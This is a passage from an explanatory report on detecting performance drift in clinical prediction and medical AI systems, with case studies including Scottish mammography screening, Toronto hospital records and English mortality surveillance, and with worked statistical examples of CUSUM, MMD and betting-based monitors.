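This was possible because the hospitals pooled their patients. The later group had 25,677 patients, or about 2,100 per hospital, so an average hospital alone would have filled its first window of 2,000 patients only near the end of the study.

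Refitting also needs more data because it has more weights to estimate. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, refitting never did better than recalibration and often needed far more patients to come close. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* helps to explain why recalibration can be enough. In a registry of intensive-care patients from 2010 to 2020, the links between many risk factors and death changed, but the changes partly offset each other. The model still ranked patients well and mainly needed a new baseline risk.

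Recalibration cannot restore a model that has lost its ability to rank patients, as the Boston sepsis model partly had. Any update can also suit some patients better than others. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, researchers followed models of death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery through records from 2014 to 2023. They monitored and updated each model for the whole patient population, as is usual, and such an update could leave one group with worse predictions than another.

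A retrained model can be out of date from the start if outcomes take years to observe. Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, tested models of heart disease and stroke on the past records of 1.1 million patients in England. The models predict five-year risk, so a model intended for use in 2005 could be trained only on patients seen before 2000. The team found that training on the latest data improved discrimination, but that a model could remain miscalibrated if the rate of disease had changed.

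### When treatment changes the outcome

All these methods treat the recorded outcome as the correct answer, but in a live system the prediction may have changed that outcome. The protocol *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* raises this concern about T-MACS, a decision aid already in use, because using it changes both the mix of patients and the link between their test results and outcomes.

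Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of kidney injury, and staff receive an alert for anyone above 30%. The alerts lead to treatment that prevents half of the 40 injuries that would otherwise occur, so only 20 are recorded. On a calibration curve, the model appears to predict twice the true risk, and either detector could signal decay even though the model is working as intended.

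Updating the model would then do harm. After recalibration, the same kind of patient has a predicted risk of 20%, which is below the alert threshold. Staff get no alert and don't give the treatment, so the injury rate returns to 40 in every 100 patients. The next update raises the prediction to 40%, and the cycle repeats. Retraining has the same effect and can be harder to spot, because the model may learn that a dangerous blood result is fairly safe when patients with that result do well because doctors act on it.

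This can't explain the overprediction at the veterans' hospitals, because no doctor used those models. It also matters less for the Pennsylvania model, because a conversation about care is much less likely to prevent a death than a drug is to prevent a kidney injury. But when a model in use is linked to an effective treatment, a falling event rate could mean either that the model has decayed or that the treatment it prompts is preventing events. Staff know when an alert changed what they did, so a hospital that records this can at least examine treated and untreated patients separately.

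Jean Feng, a biostatistician at the University of California, San Francisco, and her colleagues have studied one remedy, which is to monitor only the untreated patients. This alone creates a new bias, because untreated patients mostly have low predicted risk, and the group changes as doctors come to trust the model more or less. Feng and colleagues showed that monitoring can still be valid if it compares patients with similar characteristics and predictions, provided that either doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to any risk missing from the record or the bias in that choice stays constant over time. They built a CUSUM this way and tested it on past data for a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, where it detected a loss of calibration during the pandemic.

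The drawback is a loss of information about the patients who matter most. If doctors treat 95 of every 100 high-risk patients, only the five untreated patients can show whether the high predictions are still right, and those five may have looked healthier in ways the record does not capture. In the researchers' simulations, too much trust in a model could delay detection of its decline.

A hospital can avoid relying on doctors' choices by withholding alerts for a small, randomly chosen group of patients. Feng and colleagues have also compared monitoring based on such experimental data with monitoring based on ordinary records. Random selection makes the two groups comparable, but some patients lose a useful warning. In the example above, suppose the true risk falls from 40% to 30% and treatment still prevents half of the injuries. A CUSUM that gives a false alarm about once per 1,000 withheld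 alerts would need roughly 110 patients whose alerts were withheld to detect the fall. If the hospital withheld ten alerts a month, detection would take 11 months, and about 16 patients would suffer an injury that treatment could have prevented.

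## Toronto hospitals and Scottish breast screening: detecting change before outcomes are known

Kidney injuries appear within days, so a hospital can soon check a model's predictions against them. But in breast screening, an outcome can take three years to appear. A study in north-east Scotland found that an AI system's results can change greatly in that time, even when nobody has altered the system.

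### A software upgrade in Scottish breast screening

Researchers led by Clarisse de Vries tested Mia, Kheiron Medical Technologies' program for reading mammograms (breast X-rays). Mia gives each woman a score from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of cancer and recommends recalling her for more tests if the score reaches a threshold. The researchers ran it on past mammograms from 55,916 women whom the NHS in Grampian had screened between April 2016 and March 2019. Mia was not in live use there, so it affected nobody's care and staff had no chance to notice a fault.

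Two people had read each woman's mammograms, with a third to settle disagreements, and the service recalled 5.0% of women. Mia would have recalled 47.7% at the vendor's standard threshold. Its AUC was 0.95, so it ranked women very well, but the threshold did not suit this model of mammography machine, on which nobody had evaluated Mia before. The vendor calculated a higher threshold from a sample of local images.

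The higher threshold exposed a second problem. On four of the five machines, Mia's recall rate jumped partway through the study, at a different time on each. The researchers checked the technical data stored with the images and found that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
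| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| Share of cancers the first reader caught | 85.4% | 87.9% |

Rotalinti and colleagues use the case to show that a change in measurement can cause covariate drift even when the patients stay the same. The human readers saw the same images and did no worse after the upgrade, so they had little reason to suspect a change.

If Mia had been in live use, staff would probably have noticed recalls tripling. An upgrade that lowered the scores could have been more dangerous. Recalls would have fallen, few people would have complained about the lighter workload, and the missed cancers would have appeared much later. The missing amiodarone reminders in Boston went unnoticed for a similar reason.

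With separate thresholds for the two software versions, Mia's recall rate fell to 13.0%, still above the 9% limit for the UK programme. In the test data, Mia would have recalled 277 of the 303 women whose cancers the service had found, while the first reader recalled 261.

Google's mammography system had the same problem as Mia. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run at 12 NHS sites, where the system read 9,266 cases without influencing care. The data had shifted, and the threshold needed recalibration. Vendors also regularly update their AI products, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* points out. A larger UK trial, which the University of Glasgow lists as starting in autumn 2025, should test several products with 660,000 women.

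### Why missed cancers take years to appear

A woman recalled after screening usually has a diagnosis within weeks. If screening misses a woman's cancer, she gets an all-clear, and nobody finds out until she develops symptoms or attends her next screening three years later. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* notes that cancers that appear between screenings, called interval cancers, can have a poorer prognosis than those found at screening.

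How accurate a reader appears to be depends on how long patients are followed. In Scotland the first reader caught about 86% of cancers, but that figure counts only cancers that the screening service found. The retrospective part of the Google study followed women for 39 months, long enough to include many cancers that everyone had initially missed. With those cancers counted, the first reader caught 43.7% and the AI 54.1%.

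An interval cancer is also an ambiguous label, because someone has to check the earlier mammogram and judge whether the cancer was visible. The Scottish team had reviewed 86 of its 156 interval cancers and judged that only three had been clearly visible. COVID-19 had delayed the other reviews.

Confirmed cancers are scarce too. The Grampian service found about 150 a year, or fewer than 40 per machine. It had too few after the upgrade to set a reliable new threshold, so the researchers gave the vendor 35 more cases, about one machine's yearly total.

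The staggered upgrades make the pattern harder to recognise. Suppose a national programme with 100 machines upgrades two a week. Each machine's recall rate jumps from about 11% to 30%, but the national average rises by only 0.4 percentage points a week for a year. Anyone watching the average could mistake this for the effect of an ageing population or a slow decline in the AI.

Splitting the figures by machine makes the cause much clearer. The four main machines in Grampian each screened about 90 women a week. Chance alone moves a weekly recall rate of 11% by about 3.3 points (one standard deviation), so a jump to 30% would stand out within a week or two. A service can detect such a jump without knowing who has cancer, but only if it thinks to split the data by machine. A recall rate also shows only how many scores are above the threshold, so it can miss changes elsewhere in the scores.

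### Two-sample tests

More general detectors compare recent patients with a reference sample from a period when the system worked well. A two-sample test checks whether both samples could plausibly have come from the same population. The comparison can use the system's inputs or, as Guan and colleagues describe, its outputs, such as how often it predicts each outcome and how confident its predictions are.

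For comparing many measurements at once, a common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a measure of how similar two patients are:

similarity(a, b) = e^(−(a − b)² / 2s²)

Here a and b are the patients' values, and s sets how far apart they can be and still count as similar. Identical patients have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0. The test then combines three averages:

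MMD² = average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the recent sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

Suppose two reference patients have risk scores of 0.1 and 0.2, and two recent patients have scores of 0.4 and 0.5. With s = 0.2, the similarity within each pair is 0.88 and the average similarity between the pairs is 0.35, so MMD² is about 1.1. If the recent patients also had scores of 0.1 and 0.2, MMD² would be about −0.1. The true value is zero when the populations are identical, but an estimate from a small sample can fall slightly below zero.

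To judge whether the result could be chance, a program shuffles the patients between the two samples many times and recalculates MMD² each time. If 1% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is 0.01. Four patients are too few for this, because even the most extreme split would turn up in a third of the shuffles. Dolin and colleagues warn that MMD has no guaranteed error rate if someone picks a threshold because it seems to work. They also note that tests lose power as the number of inputs grows, so a hospital may need many more patients to detect the same change.

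Comparing the model's outputs reduces this problem because it replaces a long list of inputs with one or two numbers. The detector then mostly ignores changes that don't affect the predictions, which avoids many unnecessary signals. However, it can miss a new kind of patient if the model gives them scores like those of earlier patients.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on the records of 143,049 patients who had been in the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. They built a model that predicts each day whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks, using 91 inputs, including laboratory tests, blood transfusions and imaging reports. Like Mia in Scotland, the model ran only on past records.

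The researchers first added artificial changes to the data to see which detector worked best. They chose one that applies MMD to the model's outputs, then tried it on real differences and events.

| Change | Did the detector find a shift? |
|---|---|
| Patients' sex | No |
| Patients under 65 | Yes, and more strongly at younger ages |
| Admission from a nursing home or another acute hospital | Yes |
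| Model from academic hospitals used at community hospitals | No |
| Model from community hospitals used at academic hospitals | Yes |
| More sensitive troponin test (for heart damage) at two hospitals | No |
| Change in the number of BNP tests (for heart failure) at one hospital | Yes |
| Change in the number of D-dimer tests (for blood clots) at the same hospital | Yes |
| COVID-19 pandemic | Not overall, but yes in April 2020 |

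A change in how often one hospital's doctors ordered a test had a detectable effect, but a new laboratory method did not. Staff at that hospital presumably knew about the change in ordering, and a simple count of tests would also have shown it. They would have found it much harder to judge how it affected a model with 91 inputs.

The detector found no shift when it treated the pandemic as a single period, but a comparison using the latest 14 days detected the first wave. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* explains why a shift confined to one kind of patient is especially hard to detect. Hospitals could count patients in each subgroup, but often nobody has recorded or even identified the characteristic that defines the affected group.

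The model was generally less accurate after the detected shifts. When the researchers moved it from community to academic hospitals, its AUC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 and over. After the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing, its AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The AUC fell more for some other groups, including by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system after the BNP change.

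These subgroup figures are uncertain. The published error margins come from training the model five times from different random starting points, so they don't reflect how few patients some groups may have had. The paper also reports losses only for the shifts the detector found, so it doesn't show whether the new troponin test was harmless or the detector missed its effect.

The researchers then simulated daily monitoring from March 2019 to August 2020 and found that updating the model when the detector signalled a shift worked better than updating it on a fixed schedule. The best results came from leaving 120 days between updates, training on the previous 60 days of data, and testing for shifts with 1,000 hospital stays. Longer training made the model lose what it had learned from earlier patients. An average hospital in the study contributed about 1,900 patients a year, so one hospital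 alone would need roughly six months to collect 1,000 stays.

Subasri and colleagues report that updating the model raised its AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it unchanged. An increase that large is hard to believe. It would mean the unchanged model had an AUC of at most 0.56, barely better than chance, although the original model had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the disease groups the paper describes. A misplaced decimal point is one possible explanation. The researchers also seem to have chosen the best settings by comparing results over the same 18 months, which would exaggerate the benefit. The study is therefore better evidence that updating helped than of the size of the benefit.

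Dolin and colleagues are wary of models that keep learning after launch, because they can adapt to random noise and lose accuracy without anyone noticing. Regulators also need to know which version was used for each patient. Dolin and colleagues would rather test first and retrain only when a test justifies it. The Toronto method similarly requires a signal before each update, but its test detects a shift in the data and does not confirm that accuracy has fallen. Updating also depends on knowing outcomes. Deaths within two weeks are known quickly enough, but a breast-screening model retrained on complete outcomes would be learning from mammograms at least three years old.

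### Testing by betting

Running a detector every day produces more false alarms than a single test. A hospital can compensate with a stricter threshold, but then it has to decide in advance how many times it will run the detector.

Testing by betting avoids this. The statistician starts with a notional stake of 1 and bets on each new patient. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the stake can't be expected to grow. If the data have changed in the way the statistician bet they would, the stake grows quickly.

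Suppose an AI reader normally recalls 10% of women, and the statistician bets that the rate has risen to 30%. The stake changes as follows:

- If the AI recalls the woman, multiply the stake by 0.3/0.1 = 3.
- If it doesn't, multiply the stake by 0.7/0.9 = 0.78.

At the old rate, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 1, so the game is fair. Suppose a machine's software then changes and the AI recalls 6 of the next 20 women.

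| Women screened | Recalled so far | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 3 | 4.6 |
| 13 | 4 | 8.4 |
| 17 | 5 | 11.9 |
| 20 | 6 | 21.6 |

The stake passes 20 after the twentieth woman, and the statistician signals a change. If the AI had recalled only two of the 20, the stake would have shrunk to about 0.1.

The threshold of 20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, however many times the statistician looks. Suppose 100 statisticians each start with 1, play this game when nothing has changed, and stop if they reach 20. Because the game is fair, their expected total never exceeds 100, so on average no more than five of them can reach 20. In general, a threshold of 1/α limits the chance of a false alarm to α.

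The arithmetic is the same as in Wald's test for surgical deaths, except that the stake is multiplied at each step, while Wald's test adds to a running total. Betting is more flexible because the statistician can change the bet after every patient, using everything seen so far. The limit on false alarms still holds if each bet is fair and the statistician sets it before seeing the next patient.

A single stake also has the weakness that led Page to develop the CUSUM, because a long stable period shrinks it to almost nothing. The remedy is to put in a new stake of 1 with every woman and add all the stakes together:

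new total = (1 + old total) × multiplier

Because new money goes in all the time, a threshold of 20 guarantees only that false alarms are at least 20 women apart on average, which would be useless in practice. A threshold of 5,000 guarantees an average gap (the average run length) of at least 5,000 women, or just over a year of screening on one of the main Grampian machines. Detecting the rise in this example would then take roughly 50 women, less than a week's screening.

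The guarantee assumes that patients are independent draws from one population until something changes. Dolin and colleagues consider such assumptions fragile in healthcare, where patients in the same season or at the same site tend to be alike. A busy flu season could make the stake grow even though nothing is wrong with the system. Their own two-sample tests also assume independence, but only within each period they compare.

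### Betting on the text of clinical notes

A recall rate is a single number chosen in advance, but it is much harder to decide in advance what to measure in a clinical note. A monitor that tracks only the length of notes will miss a change in how they describe medication, and one that tracks everything may be slow to detect any change.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let a program work out what to bet on as the notes arrive. After each note, it estimates when a change is most likely to have begun and trains a simple classifier to tell the notes before that date from those after it. It then scores the next note and compares the result with the average score of 30 reference notes from before monitoring began:

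multiplier = 1 + 0.5 × (score of the new note − average score of the reference notes)

If the new note scores 0.9 and the reference notes average 0.4, the multiplier is 1.25. If nothing has changed, the classifier has only learned noise, and new notes score no higher on average than the reference notes. The program can't train the classifier on the reference notes, because that would make the comparison unfair. The limit on false alarms strictly holds only as the reference set becomes very large, but 30 reference notes were enough in simulations.

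The researchers tried several ways of turning a note into numbers. One uses an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Another has a language model suggest yes-or-no questions about the notes and answer them. In a trial on restaurant reviews, the researchers raised the share that mentioned ambience from 52% to 88%. The question-based method soon included questions about ambience and detected the change fastest. It even beat a fixed monitor that the researchers had set up to look for ambience, apparently because a written description of a change can be a poor match for the actual change.

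The clinical test used notes from the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco. The vendor of the department's AI note-writing tool had updated the underlying model on 25 February 2026 without saying what had changed. The researchers had 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after. They compared each AI draft with the version the doctor signed and monitored the edits, which are useful because they are available as soon as the doctor signs the note.

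All the versions that learned what to bet on detected the update faster than the fixed monitors. Embeddings worked better than questions here, probably because the update had changed the whole structure of the drafts. The questions showed more clearly what had changed. In one run, the share of notes in which the doctor removed unnecessary or redundant content fell from 91% to 68%. Many of the rheumatologists independently said that the notes were better organised and contained less unnecessary information.

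The result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the date of the update and drew their test sequences from past notes. A hospital would need to run the method live to learn how often it raises an alarm for trivial reasons. The version with questions could also raise false alarms if the language model that answers them changes during monitoring.

### Harmless change and hidden decay

A detector that works without outcome data can show that something has changed, but not whether the change made things worse. The San Francisco monitor, for example, detected an update that doctors liked.

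The opposite failure is more serious. If better treatment halves the rate of kidney injury among otherwise identical patients, the model will overstate everyone's risk. Its inputs and outputs will stay the same, so a detector that compares only those will miss the error.

Dolin and colleagues propose testing for the two problems separately. One test looks for a change in the data. The other looks for a loss of performance greater than the hospital is willing to tolerate:

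performance before − performance now > τ

The hospital sets τ in advance, for example at five percentage points of sensitivity. With a large enough sample, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, so τ keeps the test from signalling a loss too small to matter. A second version of the test compares current performance with a fixed minimum, which would also catch a system that has performed poorly from the start.

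They also suggest testing whether correct and incorrect predictions have moved between groups of patients, which can reveal a decline that the average hides.

In their scheme, a change in the data triggers the test of performance. If the first test used only inputs, it would miss the improved treatment, so they add a test that compares inputs and outcomes together. The added test requires labels, so a hospital has to keep collecting some even when its patients appear unchanged.

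A hospital needs to label fewer patients if it chooses them carefully. Suppose a model flags 500 of 10,000 patients, about 20% of them correctly, and the hospital can review only 200 records. A random sample would include about ten flagged patients, so the estimated share of correct flags would have a standard error of 13 percentage points. Reviewing 100 flagged and 100 unflagged patients would reduce that error to four points. The hospital can still estimate overall accuracy if it weights the two groups by their true sizes.

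Software can also choose which patients to label one at a time, a method called active learning. For instance, it can pick cases on which several models disagree, since a model often performs badly on these. Dolin and colleagues cite work showing that two-sample tests can remain valid when labels are chosen this way. A simple average over the labelled cases would be misleading, though, because too many of them would be difficult. This method can also miss cases where a model is confidently wrong, so some labels should still come from patients picked at random.

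Spending more money doesn't make a missed cancer appear sooner, so breast screening has to rely partly on substitutes for the true outcome. Dolin and colleagues call these surrogate labels and warn that they can become less reliable over time. Grampian already had a good substitute because human readers had assessed every woman's images. The readers' recall rate stayed about the same while Mia's tripled, which suggests that the women had not changed and the fault lay in how Mia scored the new images. The comparison would be weaker if the readers could see Mia's results first, because they might start to agree with its mistakes.

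## Death-rate signals across English hospitals: monitoring many sites at once

Splitting the Scottish recall figures by machine would have exposed the fault within a week or two. But every extra chart is another source of false alarms, and a national service may need thousands. England has long experience of this problem, though with hospital deaths, not AI. Since 2007, a team at Imperial College London has run CUSUM charts on deaths at every general hospital trust in England, and it writes to the trusts whose charts signal. (A trust is an NHS organisation that runs one or more hospitals.)

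### How the letters work

The team, known as the Dr Foster Unit, uses the record hospitals submit for every admission. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues describe the method in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (2018). A model estimates each patient's risk of death from details such as age, diagnosis, other illnesses and whether the admission was an emergency. A chart like those for heart surgeons then tests whether the odds of death have doubled. Each of about 135 trusts has a chart for each of 122 diagnoses and procedures, more than 16,000 in all.

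The team reviews each signal before writing to the trust's chief executive, with a copy to the regulator. It does not write if the chart covers fewer than five expected deaths, or if it has written about the same problem in the past nine months. According to Imperial College London, the letters list chance, poor data and an unusual mix of patients as possible reasons for the signal, and contain no conclusion about care.

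The system is fairly slow. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) found a median of 15 weeks between a chart crossing its threshold and the letter.

### Deaths at Stafford

Mid Staffordshire was among the first trusts to receive several letters. Its main hospital, in Stafford, already had a high score on a simpler measure devised by the unit's founder, Brian Jarman:

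standardised mortality ratio = 100 × observed deaths / expected deaths

The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013) published the trust's mortality ratios, which were above the national average of 100 every year from 1997/98 to 2007/08. In 2006/07 the trust had 870 deaths against 683 expected, a ratio of 127. The excess of 187 is about seven times the variation that chance alone would produce. But deaths across the whole trust were only 1.27 times expected, and a CUSUM testing for doubled deaths starts to rise at 1.44 times. Charts for single diagnoses were more likely to detect a problem confined to a few kinds of patient.

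In April 2007 Dr Foster Intelligence, a company that works with the unit, published a mortality ratio of 127 for the trust for 2005/06, the fourth highest in England. Between July and November, Imperial wrote to the trust about bowel operations, aneurysms, peritonitis and circulatory disease. The regulator, then the Healthcare Commission, had its own charts, which signalled for diabetes, epilepsy and aneurysm repair.

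The trust's managers blamed coding, the clerical work of turning a patient's notes into standard diagnosis codes. They checked the records of 15 patients who had died after admission for fainting or abdominal pain, and changed the diagnosis in 12, but did not check the care those patients had received. The director of nursing also compared the trust's crude death rate of 1.3% with a national range of 1.5% to 3%, and reported no obvious major problem. Jarman told the inquiry that the figure should have been 1.9%, and that a crude rate does not account for how old and ill the patients are. Among emergency patients, the trust's death rate was 30% above the national average.

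The regional health authority was sceptical of the ratios too. Six of the ten trusts with the highest ratios were in its region, the West Midlands, and it commissioned Birmingham University to study the statistic. The authority's own analysts pointed out that death rates in the region's general population were normal. The inquiry found this unconvincing, since excess deaths at one hospital would hardly change a regional total.

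Some of the doubts were reasonable. When the regulator reviewed the signals in January 2008, it thought miscoding or double counting might explain several of them, but nobody had checked whether poor care explained the rest.

### What staff and patients had reported

Peter Shanahan, the health authority's finance director, told the inquiry that the ratio had not overly worried him because there was no other evidence of a problem. Norman Halliday had taken a similar view of Bristol's death rates. Stafford had plenty of other evidence, but most of it was inside the trust.

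A consultant, Dr Daggett, had been raising concerns with senior managers since 2001. In the 2006 staff survey, 47% of respondents did not want to be treated in their own hospital. After a diabetic patient died in April 2007 without her insulin, the trust's solicitor concluded from talking to staff that similar failures were happening regularly.

In October 2007 Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, complained that senior colleagues had told her to falsify waiting times. She had filed incident reports before and received no response. After her complaint, colleagues threatened her, and she left the following June. The inquiry did not rule on her allegations against individuals, but accepted her account as broadly reflecting the state of the department. If staff were entering false times to meet the four-hour target, a chart of routinely recorded waiting times could have looked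 fine while care was getting worse.

A trainee doctor who joined the same department that month telephoned the regulator three times before anyone responded. By early 2008, 30 to 40 patients and relatives had also contacted the regulator. These complaints, the death-rate signals and the trust's poor cooperation led to an unannounced visit in February and a formal investigation in March. Inspectors found that the department had one emergency consultant, though the professional college recommended at least four, and that receptionists were deciding how urgently patients needed care. The Healthcare Commission (2009) reported deficiencies at "virtually every stage" of emergency care.

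Robert Francis, a barrister, then led two inquiries. The first backed the regulator's findings and, according to Digital Health's *Mid Staffs report demands stats overhaul* (2010), called for changes to how hospitals' death rates are compared. In the second, Francis credited the discovery partly to the death rates but mainly to a determined group of patients and relatives. He accepted that studying the statistic was reasonable, but found that the argument over it had distracted managers from protecting patients. He wrote that the owner of a nuclear power station who hears of a possible leak should first examine the plant, not challenge the informant. He did not find bad coding reassuring either, because a trust with unreliable records cannot know how its patients are faring.

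Death rates and staff complaints had both indicated problems for years before 2008. The inquiry's evidence cannot show which could have exposed the failures sooner, because nobody with the power to investigate had considered the two together.

A standardised mortality ratio also cannot show how many patients died because of poor care. Full Fact's *How many people died "unnecessarily" at Mid Staffs?* (2013) examines the widely reported figure of up to 1,200 such deaths. The ratio compares totals, and only a review of each patient's notes could suggest which deaths were avoidable.

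### False alarms across thousands of charts

Imperial sets its thresholds so that each chart has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year. That seems very strict for one chart, but across the country it gives:

135 trusts × 122 charts × 0.001 ≈ 17 false alarms a year

Cecil, Bottle and colleagues estimate that chance could account for 49 of the 255 signals (19%) between January 2011 and November 2013. With a conventional 5% threshold, chance alone would produce more than 800 signals a year.

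The same threshold also produces more false alarms at a busy hospital. Suppose a chart averages one false alarm per 1,000 patients. A hospital with 100 such patients a year has a false alarm every ten years, while one with 2,000 has two a year. In 2011 Alex Bottle and Paul Aylin of the Imperial team addressed this problem in *Predicting the false alarm rate in multi-institution mortality monitoring*. Imperial now adjusts each chart's threshold for the number of patients a year and their death rate, so that every chart has about the same yearly chance of a false alarm.

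The public inquiry lists a false alarm chance of 0.2% to 0.5% for each of the four Stafford letters, higher than for Imperial's later letters. If 120 independent charts each had a 0.5% chance of a false alarm in a year, a trust with nothing wrong would have about one chance in 1,300 of four or more signals in eight months. Across 135 such trusts, the chance of this happening at least once is about 10%. The letters were good grounds for inspecting the hospital, but they did not prove that its care was poor.

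### What the letters led to

Between April 2007 and October 2016 the charts produced 860 signals, and Imperial sent letters about 654 of them. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues examined the regulator's files on 204 letters from 2011 to 2013. The regulator had asked trusts to investigate 154 of these.

| What the trust reported | Share of the 154 investigations |
|---|---|
| Care that could be improved | 69% |
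| Failings that may have affected patients' outcomes | 25% |
| Coding problems, with or without problems in care | 50% |
| Coding problems only | 14% |

The first figure probably overstates how accurate the signals are. A typical review covered 24 patients' notes, and the study had no comparison group of hospitals without a signal, where a similar review might also have found something to improve. The 25% is more informative, although trusts were judging their own care. The table also suggests that the managers at Stafford were wrong to treat coding as an alternative explanation to poor care, since trusts that found coding problems usually found problems with care too.

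In a statement for the REF, a national assessment of university research, Imperial credits its monitoring with saving lives. Deaths fell after the signals, but most of the fall came before the letters could have had any effect, because they typically took about three months to arrive. The average chart had 3.8 deaths a month against 2.0 expected in the three months up to a signal, and 2.5 against 1.9 in the next three months.

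Some trusts may have noticed the deaths themselves. Another likely reason is regression to the mean. A chart is most likely to signal after a run of bad luck, which usually does not last. A hospital that changes an AI system after a signal could likewise credit the change with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

### Twenty sites and one small shift

Imperial charts each trust separately, so its charts can detect a large change at one trust but may all miss a small change at several. Combining data across trusts can help, depending on how many have changed and whether anyone knows which ones.

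Suppose 20 sites each report a weekly measure of an AI system's errors, and the measure normally varies by one standard deviation. It then rises by 0.3 standard deviations at some or all sites. For a measure with a normal distribution, the average gain on a well-designed CUSUM is:

gain per week = (size of shift)² / 2 = 0.3² / 2 = 0.045

With one false alarm per 1,000 weeks, the rule of thumb for surgical charts gives a detection delay of ln(1,000)/0.045, or 153 weeks, at a single site. If all 20 sites shift, evidence builds up 20 times as fast on a chart of their combined results, and the delay falls to 8 weeks.

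If only five of the 20 sites shift, the other 15 add noise but no evidence. The combined result moves by 5 × 0.3/√20 = 0.34 standard deviations, hardly more than the shift at a single site. The delay is then 123 weeks, provided the chart is designed for a movement that small. A chart designed for a shift at all 20 sites would lose 0.45 points a week on average and might not signal for a very long time.

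Another approach, called scanning, is to run a chart for each of the 15,504 possible sets of five sites. To keep the overall rate at one false alarm per 1,000 weeks, each chart can have only one per 15.5 million weeks. The delay is then ln(15,504,000)/0.225, or 74 weeks, where 0.225 is the combined gain from five affected sites. If the hospitals know which five sites to watch, they need only one chart, and the delay is 31 weeks.

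| Chart | Sites that shift | Delay by the rule of thumb | Delay by a fuller calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site alone | That site | 153 weeks | 65 weeks |
| All 20 combined | All 20 | 8 weeks | 6 weeks |
| All 20 combined | Five | 123 weeks | 56 weeks |
| Every set of five | Five | 74 weeks | Up to 62 weeks |
| Five known in advance | Those five | 31 weeks | 20 weeks |

The rule overstates the delays, as it does for surgery, and under the fuller calculation scanning no longer has a clear advantage over pooling. Sixty-two weeks is an upper limit because the sets overlap and their charts tend to give false alarms together, so a designer who simulated the whole scan could choose a lower threshold. In both columns, knowing the right five sites saves a great deal of time.

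The first row does not account for false alarms adding up across separate charts. If all 20 sites ran a chart with a false alarm every 1,000 weeks, there would be a false alarm somewhere about once a year. Keeping the total to one per 1,000 weeks would raise the delay at a given site from 153 to 220 weeks by the rule of thumb, although if five sites were affected, the first signal would usually come sooner than that.

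If even imprecise remarks from staff narrow the search to ten sites that include the affected five, only 252 sets of five remain to scan, and the delay estimated by the rule of thumb falls from 74 weeks to 55.

### Choosing the sites after seeing the data

The saving holds only if the sites are chosen without using the data being tested. Suppose nothing has changed at any of the 20 sites, and a manager picks the five with the worst results over the past year. Their combined result will typically be about 2.7 standard deviations worse than expected. A result that bad would occur by chance about once in 300 tests if the five sites had been chosen in advance, but it is the average result for the worst five of 20, so the test's stated error rate no longer applies.

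Staff reports can cause the same error less obviously. Nurses may complain because several false alerts happened to come in one week, and a chart that includes that week counts the same chance cluster twice. The simplest solution is to chart only data from after the complaint. To use the earlier data, the hospitals need the stricter threshold for scanning, which already allows for every possible choice of five.

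Looking at several sites can also undermine a guarantee that holds for each one alone, according to *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025). If flu reaches one town a week before the next, someone who watches both hospitals can predict when the second chart will be high and declare a change then. The paper's definitions therefore allow a decision about one site to depend on data from all of them. They also extend the average run length to the time until at least a given number of sites have signalled falsely, which would suit a health service that investigates only when, for example, three sites signal.

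*Sequential Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams with Differential Privacy* (2026) addresses how to detect a change at an unknown number of sites while protecting the records. Differential privacy limits how much a small change in the data, such as one altered record, can affect the chance of any result. The limit is a factor of e^ε, so with ε = 0.5 the chance can change by at most 65%. This protection requires adding randomness, and stronger privacy generally makes detection slower.

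*Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) considers an observer who can check only one data stream at a time and does not know which stream has changed. The observer needs rules for where to look next and when to signal a change. A small team that reviews patient records by hand has much the same problem, and could use staff reports to decide which hospital to visit first.

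### Thresholds that do not transfer

The 20-site example assumes that every site has the same normal variation and a known baseline, but real sites differ. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested a CUSUM on 16 simulated diseases in each of three simulated populations. The CUSUM monitored the difference in a risk model's error rates between two insurance groups, and its threshold was six times each run's normal variation.

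The chart detected 40 of the 48 changes that the researchers introduced. All 27 false alarms came from one population, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The second population had the noisiest baseline, so the rule gave it the highest threshold, which made changes harder to detect. No single population had the ordinary trade-off between false alarms and missed changes that appears when the results are averaged over all three. With only three populations and no real patients, the study shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is.

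Each site therefore needs to set its threshold from its own stable data. After 12 weeks, the estimate of a site's normal level has a standard error of 0.29 standard deviations, almost as large as the shift in the example. Reducing that to 0.1 takes 100 weeks. A new AI system may change before then, and a small hospital may have to use a baseline from similar sites and accept less certain error rates.

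### Causes shared by all sites

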